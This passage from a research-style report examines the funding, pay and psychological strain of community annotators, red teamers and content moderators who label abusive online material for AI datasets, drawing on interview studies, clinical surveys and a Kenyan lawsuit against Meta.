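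Under this scheme, the people who read the most about murdered women were paid the least per article. Someone who labelled five articles received at least $90, or $18 per article. One participant labelled sixty, for which the maximum payment was $190, or about $3 per article. The researchers intended the payments to reward people for taking part at all. A flat rate per article would have avoided the disparity, but it would have encouraged people to read more than they could comfortably bear.

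Participants were mostly positive about the payments, though Gao and colleagues add that unhappy participants may have kept quiet. Some participants were surprised to be paid, comparing the project with others they had known, which suggests that many of these activists were used to doing such work for nothing.

### What the published figures omit

Even the projects that publish pay rates report only part of their costs. The $9,600 for *Directed Social Regard* covers wages but not the agency's fee. It also excludes three language-technology experts who marked nearly 14,000 words and phrases before the annotators could start, the researchers who sat in on discussions, and the work of getting two ethics approvals. The payments Gao and colleagues list do not cover live interpretation between three languages or the team's time over about a year.

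The cost of other projects, including Uli, cannot be determined. For ALTO, Zhang and colleagues gave their partner organisations money that included compensation for the annotators, but neither the total nor anyone's share is public. The "annotation budget" they report is a number of labels, not a sum of money.

Researchers who buy annotation from a commercial supplier may not know how much the annotators are paid. One dataset builder interviewed by Zhao and colleagues believed the supplier had adjusted pay fairly between countries but could not get exact amounts because they were confidential. Another used a platform whose design made it difficult to hear from workers directly. Community-led groups can therefore find very little information on the going rate.

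### Who paid for the existing datasets

A US graduate fellowship supported the work on WinoQueer, but this kind of funding pays the student, not a community's annotators. ALTO had backing from the Swedish government's aid agency Sida, the United Nations Population Fund and the Christchurch Call Foundation, which works against violent extremism online.

Two funders gave Uli money, and a third, the code-hosting company GitHub, gave support in kind. The first award came from the Digital Society Challenge, which the impact investor Omidyar Network India launched in 2020 to protect people from online risks such as fraud and misinformation. Omidyar wanted new products or services that would reach many Indians, and it excluded research and surveys from this call. Uli fitted because it is a browser tool, but a proposal for the labelled posts alone might well have looked like research. Arora and colleagues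 present the dataset as the basis for one feature of the tool, alongside others that needed no machine learning.

The second funder was Mozilla's Data Futures Lab, a programme for new ways of managing data. Its 2023 awards were worth up to $100,000 over twelve months, starting that January. Uli's annotators had finished in July 2022, so the award came too late to pay for the original labelling. In a profile of the project, Mozilla says its support was for the next stage, in which ordinary users would contribute slurs and labels.

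Applicants for the 2023 awards needed a working prototype, a core team and the legal ability to receive a grant from a US charity. These requirements are reasonable precautions for a funder, but they mean that someone else has to pay for the first stage, when a group has little more than an idea and a few volunteers, and perhaps no bank account.

People who build fair datasets at better-resourced institutions describe similar trouble. Zhao and colleagues found that a lack of resources affected every phase of the work, from design to maintenance. One interviewee said it is hard to persuade anybody to spend "thousands and thousands" on a dataset of recordings. Another said that scraping the web may be the most efficient method, while gathering diverse data ethically is "really hard and really expensive". Two interviewees had turned to smaller, evaluation-only datasets, partly because they doubted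 that anyone would train a model on a fair dataset unless it was very large.

Interviewees also said that machine-learning researchers gain more recognition for models than for data, so academics who might help a community group have a professional reason to work on something else. Most interviewees worked in North America or Europe. All had managed to build at least one dataset, and groups that never did probably face greater difficulties.

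### Short grants and unfunded upkeep

Both of Uli's cash funders have since wound down the operations that supported it. Paul (2023), in *Impact fund Omidyar Network to exit India*, reported that Omidyar Network India would stop making new investments and leave the country by the end of 2024. According to Siegel Family Endowment's *Building a Human-Centric Data Economy* (2024), the Data Futures Lab ran as a separate initiative from 2021 to 2024, and the wider Mozilla Foundation planned to continue its approach. So within two and a half years of the end of annotation, neither programme was available in its old form to a team seeking more money.

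Datasets of abuse need long-term upkeep because people invent new slurs and give old words new meanings. Dharini Priscilla, who annotated Tamil for Uli, told Mozilla (2024) that Tamil slurs can change from one city to the next. Posts also vanish when users delete them or a platform changes hands, and several of the dataset builders whom Zhao and colleagues interviewed worried about finding replacements that would keep a dataset balanced. They also struggled to find out who was using their data, since a citation may refer only to the idea behind the dataset. This makes it hard to show a funder that upkeep is worth paying for.

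Uli did find some money for maintenance. By April 2024, researchers, activists and feminist organisations had expanded the project's list of slurs, which is separate from its labelled posts, to more than 600 entries in four languages, with notes on each slur's meaning, use and severity. Mozilla presented the result as an expanded dataset, which suggests that one way to get maintenance funded is to make it part of something new. A group that only wants to keep its existing labels accurate has a weaker case for funding. The amount needed can also be so small that it hardly justifies a grant application. Relabelling a tenth of the Uli posts each year, for example, would cost about $630 in wages on the assumptions above.

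Applying for funding is also unpaid work. In *The Data Futures Lab welcomes its 2024 Infrastructure Fund awardees*, Mozilla (2024) announced five awards of up to $50,000 each from more than 250 applications, so at least 98% of applicants got no award. If each application took 20 hours, applicants spent at least 5,000 hours competing for up to $250,000. That is 1,000 hours per award, nearly as much as the whole Uli-sized project in the table.

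Competition for funding is also heavy in Europe. The European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* reports that the fund distributed €2.4 million in new grants in 2025 and received a record 325 proposals. Split equally, that would have been about €7,400 per proposal. The fund supports all kinds of public-interest work on AI, and annotation can only be a small part of that.

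A grant for a specific project may cover little or none of an organisation's overhead, the running costs that belong to no single dataset. These include keeping the accounts, holding data securely and answering annotators' messages between projects. Core support is money that an organisation can spend on such things as it sees fit. The Ford Foundation gave the Association for Progressive Communications, an international network of civil society groups, $520,000 of core support from November 2023 to October 2026 for work on online gender-based violence. At about $173,000 a year, that could keep several people employed between projects. However, the grant is for coordinating civil society in global policy discussions and went to an established organisation, so a new group of annotators would struggle to get similar support.

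### Paying people in other countries

Raising the money does not guarantee that it reaches the annotators. Gao and colleagues had participants from 35 countries and found that their own universities had little guidance or infrastructure for paying them. The process took a lot of time, some payments arrived late, and researchers ended up advancing funds. Salaried academics can sometimes afford to do that, but volunteers mostly can't, and an annotator counting on $60 may not be able to wait for a late payment.

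Working through local organisations, as Zhang and colleagues did for ALTO, avoids many small international transfers. A partner in Kenya can pay a Kenyan annotator far more easily than an American university can. The partner then takes on the contracts and bookkeeping, which is one more reason for a grant to include overhead. This works only where a suitable organisation exists and has enough staff to help.

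Funding cuts to community organisations can also harm the annotation projects that rely on them. ILGA-Europe's *Treasurer's Report 2025* describes the effect on one network of LGBTI organisations when the United States terminated its foreign assistance. ILGA-Europe had budgeted for modest growth in 2025 but unexpectedly lost funding, and in March its board approved a restructuring that included changes to staffing. ILGA-Europe does not build AI datasets, so its losses do not show that any annotation project was cancelled. But annotation projects get a good deal of help from community organisations. ALTO's main annotators were members of its partner groups or consultants to them, and the WinoSemitism researchers found respondents partly through Jewish student organisations. A project that never received aid money could still lose its recruiter, its translator or the organisation due to hold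 its grant.

### Money from the companies under test

Technology companies are obvious funders because they have money and a direct interest in finding out how their systems treat people. But a bias benchmark may make their products look bad, so a group that accepts their support has to worry that publishing a bad result could cost it a second grant. If the group declines the money, its members may have to go back to working unpaid.

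Interviewees in the study by Zhao and colleagues complained that companies and elite universities dominate fair-dataset work because they have the resources. One objected that a handful of companies control the most important tools and also get to define what is fair. Another said that large companies do their "responsible AI shenanigans" for marketing and move on when something newer comes along. If that is right, company money is unreliable even for a group whose findings offend nobody. These are opinions from people in the field, not measurements of how sponsorship changes results. Sony Research funded the study and several of the researchers worked at Sony AI, but interviewees still criticised companies and the researchers published the criticism.

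GitHub was an awkward source of in-kind support for Uli because someone used the platform to host an app that listed Indian Muslim women for a mock "auction". Mozilla's profile of Uli mentions the app as an example of the abuse Indian women face. Nothing suggests that GitHub's support affected what the annotators counted as abuse. But in-kind support such as free software services doesn't provide money to pay people to read 2,100 posts.

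## Interviews and testimony: how annotators describe the strain

No published interview study seems to cover people who labelled abuse aimed at their own group. *Emotional Toll and Coping Strategies*, by AlEmadi and Zaghouani, examines how hate speech affects annotators, but it draws on existing literature. Accounts of the strain therefore have to come from people whose work only partly resembles community annotation.

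### Whom researchers asked

Volunteer moderators are probably the closest match to community annotators, because they read attacks on their own group without pay. Dosono and Semaan (2019), in *Moderation Practices as Emotional Labor in Sustaining Online Communities*, interviewed 21 moderators of 13 Reddit forums for Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders. All but one had Asian or mixed heritage. Unlike an annotator, a moderator can delete an insult or ban its author, but then has to face the users' reaction.

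According to Dosono's dissertation, *Identity Work of Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders on Reddit* (2019), Dosono sent 118 recruitment messages in early 2018, to everyone the chosen forums listed as a moderator. Former moderators were eligible, but any who were no longer listed would not have received a message.

Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, studied people doing annotation, though of much milder material. They recruited 30 workers through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. Each worker named their ethnicity, gender and ability, noted how these had helped or harmed them, and rated the fairness of a job advert and a beauty advert. They then highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, linked these to parts of their identity and explained the link. The task took 32 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour. Only five workers came back for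 an interview. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, later built an experiment on a similar idea.

Red teamers try to make an AI system produce harmful output so that its developer can fix the fault. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (December 2024) noted that there was still little empirical research on how the work affects red teamers. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that red teamers' mental health is a matter of workplace safety. They did no interviews, but draw on research into other professions, such as acting and conflict photography, and quote what red teamers have published about themselves.

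Much of their evidence on testers comes from *AURA*, for which Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people and interviewed 22 in the summer of 2023. Most were moderators or data labellers, and only seven interviewees did any red teaming. The two papers also share an author, so they should not count as independent findings.

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a later study, comes closer to community annotation. Its participants were 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group that the insult *jibangdae* labels as less able than people from universities in the capital. Each spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot demean that group, then gave an interview. Of the 117 people who had expressed interest, the researchers turned away seven who showed signs of trauma, such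 as disturbed sleep or constant watchfulness.

Paid data workers have also collected testimony. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, they investigate their own workplaces, choose the questions and publish the results as reports, comics or films. Roukaya al-Hammada, a Syrian refugee in Lebanon, interviewed her own labelling team for *If I Had Another Job, I Would Not Accept Data Annotation Tasks*. Her colleagues may have told her things they would not tell a stranger, but they may still have withheld what they did not want the team to know.

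The Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. Their report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, covers working conditions in general, and a union has an interest in exposing bad ones.

### Recognising oneself as the target

The Korean testers describe this strain most clearly. One took the chatbot's replies to express what people think but do not say aloud, and said "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". Several others began to suspect that people around them privately agreed with the chatbot. These testers found the chatbot harder to dismiss than an insulting post from one stranger, because it was trained on a large part of what society has written.

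Community annotators mostly read posts and survey answers by individuals, so this effect may be weaker for them. But someone who reads two hundred accounts of the same insult could still reach the same bleak conclusion.

Kim and colleagues also gave the testers questionnaires before and after the task. Distress rose by 1.08 standard deviations of the individual changes, a large effect. The testers also became more conscious of the stigma (0.71) and thought less well of their group's standing (0.47). Their individual self-esteem did not change detectably. Because no people outside the group did the same task, the study cannot separate the effect of being the target from the effect of spending 45 minutes with an abusive chatbot. It also had no follow-up, so it does not show how long the distress lasted.

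Two of the testers rated their discomfort with *jibangdae* stereotypes at the lowest point on a four-point scale. One was the woman who felt the whole world was speaking to her, and the other felt drained and ashamed afterwards. Two accounts are limited evidence, but they are a reason not to rely on volunteers' own estimates of how easily they will be upset.

Mild material can also be hurtful. The beauty advert that Arzberger and colleagues used promised readers "the flawless fairness you truly deserve". A white woman took this to mean that she was "not pretty enough for society", while a Black woman said the line made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin. Another Black woman thought the advert presented non-white skin as inferior. A content warning for slurs and threats would not have covered this text, and nobody writing a warning could have predicted all three reactions.

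All 21 of the Reddit moderators had encountered microaggressions (indirect or casual slights) against themselves or members of their forums. Many coped by distancing themselves emotionally. One moderator found a threatening message "kind of funny" and showed it to a friend, who was horrified. The moderator explained that she had to "emotionally divorce" herself because the work would otherwise be too much.

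Such detachment makes the strain hard for project organisers to notice, and it may also affect the labels. A content worker whom Zhang, Amores and colleagues interviewed thought that becoming hardened to harmful material could impair judgement. In a community project, this hardening would reduce the sensitivity that led the organisers to choose the annotator.

### Reliving past events

Some of the distress came from the workers' own memories. A man of white and Black Caribbean heritage in the study by Arzberger and colleagues said that recalling his childhood experiences of assimilation "can be a little bit emotional". A white woman felt guilty when she considered the advantages her skin colour had given her. A Black woman said the reflection was not difficult because she had faced discrimination throughout her childhood. The same question can affect people differently, even when they have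 all experienced discrimination.

The procedure prompted these memories by asking workers how their identity had affected their lives. Most annotation tasks do not ask for this, but the surveys behind WinoQueer and WinoSemitism asked respondents to write down what had harmed them. Reliving the past may therefore burden the respondents at least as much as it burdens the annotators who later read their answers. A project that offers support only to its annotators would leave the respondents without any.

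The Korean testers drew on their memories to test the chatbot. One had heard that parents in a certain neighbourhood wanted tutors only from prestigious universities, and turned this into a scene for the chatbot to act out. Another felt ashamed because he had kept using his own experience to try to get the chatbot to call people like him inferior, even though he counted none of his attempts as a success. A count of the harmful items he produced would miss much of what upset him. Counts of the abusive posts that annotators read similarly leave out any memories those posts bring back.

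### Feeling responsible for one's community

A woman who moderates a forum for South Asian women called it "a tiring job doing this for free". She carried on to keep the space open for other girls like her. Six of the 21 moderators said they had burned out at some point, including four of the nine women and two of the other 12. The women described harassment and misogynist comments. With numbers this small, the difference could be chance, but it could also be that people who are targeted for two reasons face more strain.

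Responsibility sometimes meant acting against people the moderators cared about. One man ran a forum for people of partly Asian descent and felt camaraderie with the Asian men who posted there. He banned some of them anyway, because they were crowding out the members the forum was meant for. An annotator faces a smaller version of this conflict when she discards a respondent's painful story because it contains no usable stereotype.

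Their sense of duty made some of the Korean testers feel they ought to accept the pain. One said that "these wounds have to accumulate" for AI to become more ethical. Another felt guilty about presenting other people's experiences to the chatbot as her own.

Teams add to this pressure when they look for people with first-hand knowledge. A tester told Zhang, Amores and colleagues that "you don't want a team full of white guys testing the feature", but also that repeatedly seeing offensive material about oneself can have a long-term effect. If a team has only one member from the targeted group, the most hurtful cases are likely to go to her, and she may feel unable to refuse because nobody else would catch the problem.

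Testers can also feel responsible for the harm. Zhang, Amores and colleagues found that the better people were at making a model produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about it. Pendse and colleagues explain this as moral injury, the guilt or shame that follows when someone commits, witnesses or fails to prevent an act that violates their moral beliefs. They call the work "interactional labor". A tester plays a malicious user, anticipates the harm, records it and starts again, whereas a moderator mostly looks at what others have made.

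Pendse and colleagues suggest that testers could feel guilty even though a chatbot is not a real victim. They cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner. The participants knew she was not real but still showed signs of stress, though less when they communicated with her only by text. The experiment makes guilt among testers plausible but does not show how common or lasting it is. Pendse and colleagues also mention that testers in a study by the AI company Anthropic felt positive about the task.

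Labelling a post as abusive is mostly observation, so this kind of moral injury seems less likely for annotators who do it. Extracting harm predicates is closer to what testers do, because the annotator reduces somebody's story to a bare insult and may feel uncomfortable about having written it.

### Having one's judgement overruled

Others often rejected the moderators' decisions. One moderator said that users sometimes called his team Nazis and at other times complained that it did too little. Some conflict arose within the teams, because Reddit gives senior moderators more power than junior ones. Four moderators disagreed with their top moderator's methods, so they left the forum and founded another. Annotators rarely have that option, since they cannot easily start a rival dataset.

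Paid workers more often describe having no time to use their judgement. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, more than half of the workers who were given estimated completion times felt the estimates were often too short for accurate work, and 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't trained for. BehanBox's *India's AI Boom Runs On Women's Unpaid Care And Cognitive Labour* cites a moderator in India who would never recommend showing a post to fewer people, because that takes longer than other decisions. The same article quotes a woman who labelled insurance data and felt like "just a label marker". She was not reading hate speech, so workers can feel interchangeable even when the content isn't upsetting.

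Fixed categories can also distort what an annotator means. A Black woman in the study by Arzberger and colleagues tagged her comment with gender but wrote mainly about people who could not afford the advertised product, so anyone who analysed only the tags would have misread her. The researchers suspect that workers sometimes fell back on a familiar category.

Many of the Korean testers felt hurt when the chatbot backed up a stereotype with statistics, but classed the reply as safe because they thought a professional assessment should put facts before feelings. One described being "overpowered by logic". Their ratings therefore understate how much of the output they found hurtful, which is a problem for a method that recruits people for their ability to recognise subtle harm.

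Community annotation projects also overrule annotators. In ALTO, an expert settled disagreements between annotators, and other projects follow the majority. An annotator may see strangers, or a single expert, decide that an insult to her own group was not one. None of these studies interviewed anyone about this, so there is less direct evidence for this strain than for the others.

### Being unable to stop

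For paid workers, the main obstacle to stopping is money. The workers AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed had a median wage of $15 an hour for a 29-hour week, or $22,620 a year, and 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. About two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said their employers paid for time without tasks. Workers who have waited hours for a task are in a poor position to refuse it if it is distressing.

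The Syrian refugees in Lebanon have even fewer alternatives. Al-Hammada writes that the country's strict labour rules make digital work extremely valuable to them, although their hours and income are irregular. As the title of her report indicates, people accept the tasks because they have no other job, so being allowed to quit does not give them much freedom.

Volunteers can quit without losing income, but loyalty may keep them from doing so, as it did the moderator who had found the job tiring. They may also stay but put in less effort. Arzberger and colleagues noticed that some workers gave very short or unrelated answers, such as the single word "Women", and interpreted this as a deliberate retreat from an emotionally demanding task, though haste or boredom would produce the same answers. If their interpretation is right, a sudden run of careless labels may mean that someone wants to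 stop and has not said so.

It is also hard to decide whether to start a task without knowing what it contains. *Locating Risk* (2025), an interview study of 23 people who design such tasks for crowd workers, describes a lack of standard procedures for warning workers. In *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), workers, task designers and platform representatives disagreed about how the warnings should work.

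The material can also affect annotators after work. Two workers surveyed by Zhang, Amores and colleagues kept revisiting past decisions outside working hours, with intrusive thoughts and guilt. Another could no longer watch certain films or listen to stories about crimes against children. The respondents were paid workers, most of them full-time, and nearly half spent more than four hours at a stretch on such content.

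Secrecy can make it harder to leave the work behind. Pendse and colleagues point out that organisations encourage or require testers to keep their findings confidential, as many content moderators must under non-disclosure agreements. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan's contribution to the Data Workers' Inquiry, on moderators of Meta's platforms in Nairobi, covers silencing, trauma and drug dependency. A community group seldom has trade secrets, but it must protect its respondents' privacy, so an annotator who may not repeat what she has read will need someone inside the project to talk to.

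### Purpose, solidarity and control

Many of the same people also valued the work. Most of the Korean testers were willing to take part again, and 14 of the 20 thought 45 minutes was too short. They felt proud of exposing a fault that outsiders might have missed, and hoped to protect others from it. One said the replies hurt her, but succeeding gave her "a sense of pride". Another was relieved when the chatbot refused to insult her group. Kim and colleagues suggest that turning pain into a contribution may have protected the testers' self-esteem, though they did not test this.

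A sense of purpose can also come from less painful work for one's own community. BehanBox describes a woman in Mumbai who records and transcribes speech for a women's health chatbot that will serve her neighbourhood. She says "the work gives me peace", and she has grown more confident and shared what she learned with other women. She also has eye strain and back pain, and paid for a doctor's consultation herself.

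Solidarity depends on whether people can find one another. Several women among the Reddit moderators became friends after discovering that the same users were harassing them all. A tester told Zhang, Amores and colleagues that group therapy helped because co-workers turned out to have the same experiences. BehanBox attributes the stronger labour activism in Kenya partly to the large moderation centres in Nairobi, where workers met in person. In India, contractors and home working keep workers apart. Community annotators usually label posts alone on their own devices, so they are unlikely to develop this solidarity unless the project brings them together.

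Control over definitions is the benefit most specific to community-led work. The moderators could write their forums' rules, and some founded new forums when the existing ones did not suit them. The Korean testers decided for themselves what counted as harmful. They included replies that treated discrimination as a fact of life and advised people to overcome it by their own effort. An outsider might well have considered those replies helpful. The Data Workers' Inquiry goes further by letting workers decide what to investigate.

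Self-selection probably makes all these benefits look larger than they would be for an average member of the group, because people who found the work pointless or unbearable have less reason to agree to an interview. The Korean testers had volunteered to discuss a sensitive subject, passed a trauma screening and given their opinions shortly after a single session, with full pay guaranteed if they stopped early. Even so, five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Organizers of longer projects cannot assume that the people keenest to continue are coping best.

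## Surveys with clinical scales: what is known from paid content moderators

Five of the 20 Korean testers reacted badly enough to need follow-up, but 20 people are too few to estimate how common serious distress is. Researchers estimate this by giving a standard questionnaire to a larger group and counting how many people score above a cut-off associated with illness. Nearly all such surveys on harmful online material cover paid content moderators, not community annotators.

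Research on the mental health of paid content moderators is recent. *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators* (Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the psychological effects of the work and ways to test whether support helps. TaskUs, an outsourcing company that supplies moderators, states that its research division co-authored the paper, so one contributor had a commercial interest in the recommendations. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) found only a few studies that tried to measure or improve reviewers' wellbeing, and little consensus on what to measure. By then companies had paid tens of millions of dollars in settlements to moderators diagnosed with PTSD.

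### Two surveys of general distress

For *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (2024), Spence and colleagues recruited moderators through professional networks and social media, and asked them to pass the survey on. Of the 213 who started the survey, 188 completed the CORE-10 and 167 finished the whole survey. The CORE-10 asks ten questions about the past week, covering anxiety, depression, trauma, physical problems, daily functioning and risk to oneself. Totals range from 0 to 40. A score of 11 is the cut-off between clinical and non-clinical groups, and 13 or more is associated with clinical depression. In this sample, 53.0% scored above the clinical cut-off and 47.6% scored 13 or more.

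The response rate for the 2024 survey is unknown, and moderators whom the job had hurt had the most reason to answer. Spence and DeMarco reduced this problem in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, a survey of one entertainment company in which about 80% of the moderators (160 people) took part. Of these, 33.75% scored 13 or more, well below the 2024 figure. Self-selection may have inflated the 2024 result, but the company's moderators were also younger, more often male, newer to the job and mostly in Asia, whereas the largest group in 2024 was from Europe. Company staff sent out the survey link, which may have made some people cautious even though the survey was anonymous.

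Both surveys included a scale for secondary and vicarious trauma. It has 17 statements, such as "most people are not trustworthy", which respondents rate from 1 to 5. Spence and colleagues wrote it for their own study because existing questionnaires did not measure both conditions together. The company's moderators averaged 44 on a scale from 17 to 85, but the scale has no cut-off, so the scores cannot show what share of them had secondary traumatic stress.

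The researchers asked how often people came across something at work that an average person might find upsetting. At the company, moderators who did so daily scored 4.68 points higher on the CORE-10 than those who did so less than monthly, and 4.49 points higher than those who did so weekly or monthly, so the two less exposed groups differed by only about 0.2 points. The trauma scores followed the same pattern, with gaps of 8.90 and 8.68 points. Distress was therefore higher among people who saw something upsetting every day, but it did not rise steadily with exposure. Distress could also increase reported exposure, since a person who is already distressed may notice more upsetting material in the same day's work.

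Support from colleagues complicates the picture. In the 2024 survey, moderators with supportive colleagues and feedback on the value of their work were less distressed, while those who felt bad about taking breaks were more distressed. Once the researchers added these factors to their model, exposure no longer had a statistically significant link with distress or trauma scores. They concluded that a good working environment protects people from the effects of the content. Testing that idea takes a model of this form:

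distress = a + b × exposure + c × support + d × (exposure × support)

If support protects people, d is negative, meaning the same exposure goes with less extra distress where support is stronger. The model Spence and colleagues describe has no such term. They would have got the same result if the moderators who saw the worst material also worked in the least supportive teams. The survey therefore doesn't establish that supportive colleagues protect people, though they may well do so.

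The evidence on professional help is just as hard to interpret. Spence and DeMarco cite an earlier survey that found no significant link between using workplace wellbeing services and mental health. People who are struggling have more reason to use these services, so the survey could have found no significant link even if the services help.

### Questionnaires compared with clinical interviews

The CORE-10 measures general distress, not any one condition. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) used separate questionnaires for PTSD and depression, and added interviews by trained clinical assessors for some participants. Their larger sample was 166 moderators working for international contractors, recruited mainly in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. The smaller one had 19 moderators in the Seattle area and a comparison group of 26 people who labelled data or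 did technical support and did not expect to see distressing content.

The table combines the three surveys. Its cutoff for depression is a score of 13 on the CORE-10 or 10 on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Group | People | Above the depression cut-off | Above the PTSD cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderators reached online (Spence and colleagues) | 188 | 47.6% | not measured |
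| Moderators at one company (Spence and DeMarco) | 160 | 33.75% | not measured |
| International moderators (Gauthier and colleagues) | 166 | 48.5% | 25.9% |
| US moderators (same study) | 19 | 42.1% | 26.3% |
| US data labellers and support staff (same study) | 26 | 30.8% | 15.4% |

The paper also gives a PTSD figure of 47.8% for the international moderators, which is 43 of the 90 who reported an event serious enough to qualify as trauma. The same 43 people make up 25.9% of all 166, so it is wrong to say that half of the moderators have PTSD, even as a summary of the questionnaire.

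The interviews are another reason to doubt the questionnaire rates. Five of the 19 US moderators scored above the PTSD cut-off, but the interviewers diagnosed current PTSD in only one of the 19, so at least four of the five high scorers did not receive that diagnosis. With so few people the true rate is very uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 26%. Still, a questionnaire score above the cut-off is a reason to assess someone and should not be reported as a case of PTSD.

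Gauthier and colleagues also report that interviewers rated PTSD symptoms as much more severe in the US moderators than in the comparison group, by 1.50 standard deviations. Much of this difference may come from the scoring method. Interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma, which they found in all 19 moderators but only one of the 26 comparison workers. The comparison group averaged 0.04 on a scale up to 80, which is the average if that one worker scored 1 and the other 25 scored 0. The moderators averaged only 5.61.

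The evidence on mood is more convincing. Interviewers found a current mood disorder in three of the 19 moderators and in none of the 26 comparison workers. Eleven moderators had had major depression at some point in their lives, compared with seven comparison workers. But nobody had assessed the moderators before they took the job, so some of those episodes may have happened before they started. Three months later, the two groups no longer differed in depression or mood disorders.

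The comparison group may be the most useful part of the study for annotation projects. Nearly a third of these customer support workers scored above the depression cut-off, although they did not read abuse for a living, and their questionnaire scores for depression and PTSD did not differ significantly from the moderators'. If a community project surveyed its annotators once and found 30% above the cut-off, it could not tell whether the abuse had contributed. Even this group is not a neutral baseline, because customer support can be stressful too and the researchers collected some of the data during the pandemic.

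Hours spent on distressing content had no significant link with PTSD or depression scores in either sample. However, most moderators spent about four hours a day or less on such content, and Gauthier and colleagues point out that such a narrow range could hide a relationship. Moderators with a poorer opinion of their workplace culture had higher depression scores in both samples, though not higher PTSD scores. In the international sample, those who had discussed the job with fewer people had more symptoms of both conditions. Not talking about the job might worsen symptoms, or worse symptoms might lead people to talk about it less.

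### The diagnoses in the Kenyan court case

Far higher rates come from a lawsuit in Nairobi, where the outsourcing firm Sama employed moderators to review content for Facebook's parent company, Meta. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, diagnosed more than 140 former moderators with PTSD and other conditions (generalised anxiety disorder and major depression). Stockwell (2024), in *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*, reports that the claimants' law firm filed his reports in court on 4 December 2024. Odongo (2026), in *The human cost of keeping social media clean*, reports that 81% of those evaluated had severe or extremely severe PTSD, and that symptoms had lasted at least a year after they left the job.

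A doctor's diagnosis is stronger evidence about an individual than a questionnaire score. Kanyanya also attributed the moderators' condition to seeing murders, suicides, sexual violence and child abuse every day, much of it on video. But people who sue over harm may not be typical of the workforce, and there was no comparison group, such as former Sama employees who had done other work in the same building. The effect of the content therefore can't be separated from that of the working conditions. Odongo describes a time limit of 50 seconds per item, pay of about $2.20 an hour and confidentiality rules that kept moderators from talking to their families. The claimants had also lost their jobs. These limitations don't make the diagnoses false, but they mean the 81% figure can't be used to estimate how many moderators develop PTSD.

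The case has moved slowly. Meta lost an appeal in September 2024 over whether Kenyan courts could hear it, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. That ruling did not test the medical evidence. Meta and Sama have defended their employment practices. In 2025 a labour court judge refused to suspend the hearing while Meta went to the Supreme Court, according to Mwananchi's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook*. In February 2026 the claimants were protesting against repeated postponements, and one of them said the delays had compounded the psychological harm, according to AllAfrica's *Kenya: Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners*. Ngugi (2026) still treated Meta's responsibility as an open question on 17 November, in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*.

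Press reports differ on the size of the claim. ABC News gives $1.6 billion for 185 moderators, while Mwananchi gives 25.9 billion shillings, or about $200 million, for 186. Odongo gives 3.6 billion shillings for almost 190 people but may have confused this case with another, since Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, links the same sum to a suit by 30 former workers.

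### From moderators to annotators

AlEmadi and Zaghouani's paper on hate speech annotators is a literature review and contains no new measurements of annotators' health. They conclude that long exposure harms annotators mentally and physically. They mention a survey of annotators and researchers in their method section, but explain under limitations that they had no ethics approval, which ruled out both interviews and surveys.

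AlEmadi and Zaghouani argue that annotators have a harder job than moderators because they must read every item closely enough to give it detailed labels. The idea is reasonable, but their source is a 2022 piece that does not compare the two jobs. Their bibliography lists it once as an unpublished manuscript and once as an article on the website of Toloka, a data-labelling company. For vicarious trauma, they rely partly on research into therapists. Their concern comes from experience building hate speech datasets, but that experience does not show how often annotators are harmed.

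That leaves the moderator surveys, and community annotation differs from moderation in ways that push the likely harm in opposite directions.

The moderators in these surveys spent far more time on distressing content than the annotators of Uli, the Indian dataset of gendered abuse. The study by Gauthier and colleagues required moderators to have done at least six hours a week of potentially distressing work for three months, or about 78 hours. Uli's annotators probably spent between 6 and 24 hours on their labels in total, so they would not have qualified. The international moderators averaged three hours a day on distressing content and would reach 24 hours in eight working days. Some annotators of AfriHate's Swahili tweets may have read for about 150 hours, which would make them more comparable to the moderators.

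Fewer hours should mean less harm, but the surveys can't be used to estimate how much less or to set a safe number of hours. Spence and her colleagues measured how often moderators saw upsetting material, not how much they saw in total. An annotator who labels abuse every evening for two weeks has daily exposure but a small total, and we can't tell from the surveys which matters more.

Text also differs from video. About 90% of the international moderators handled pornographic or explicit content, 68% handled terrorism and 66% handled child abuse. They reported an average of 13 intrusive memories of their work in two weeks. Among those with a qualifying trauma, people who tended to think in vivid images had more PTSD symptoms. Annotators who read written abuse have no footage to remember, so they may well have fewer intrusive memories, although a detailed account of an assault can produce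 mental images too. At the company that Spence and DeMarco surveyed, 76.9% of moderators saw hate speech, which is closer to what annotators read. But many also saw images of child sexual abuse, and there are no separate rates for those who saw only hate speech.

Most community annotators can skip an item or quit, which a Sama moderator with 50 seconds per item and a supervisor timing the work could not safely do. But the right to stop helps only if people use it. In the survey by Spence and colleagues, moderators who felt bad about taking breaks had more distress, more trauma symptoms and lower wellbeing. Community annotators may feel just as bad about taking breaks if they believe they are letting their community down, even when nobody would refuse them a break.

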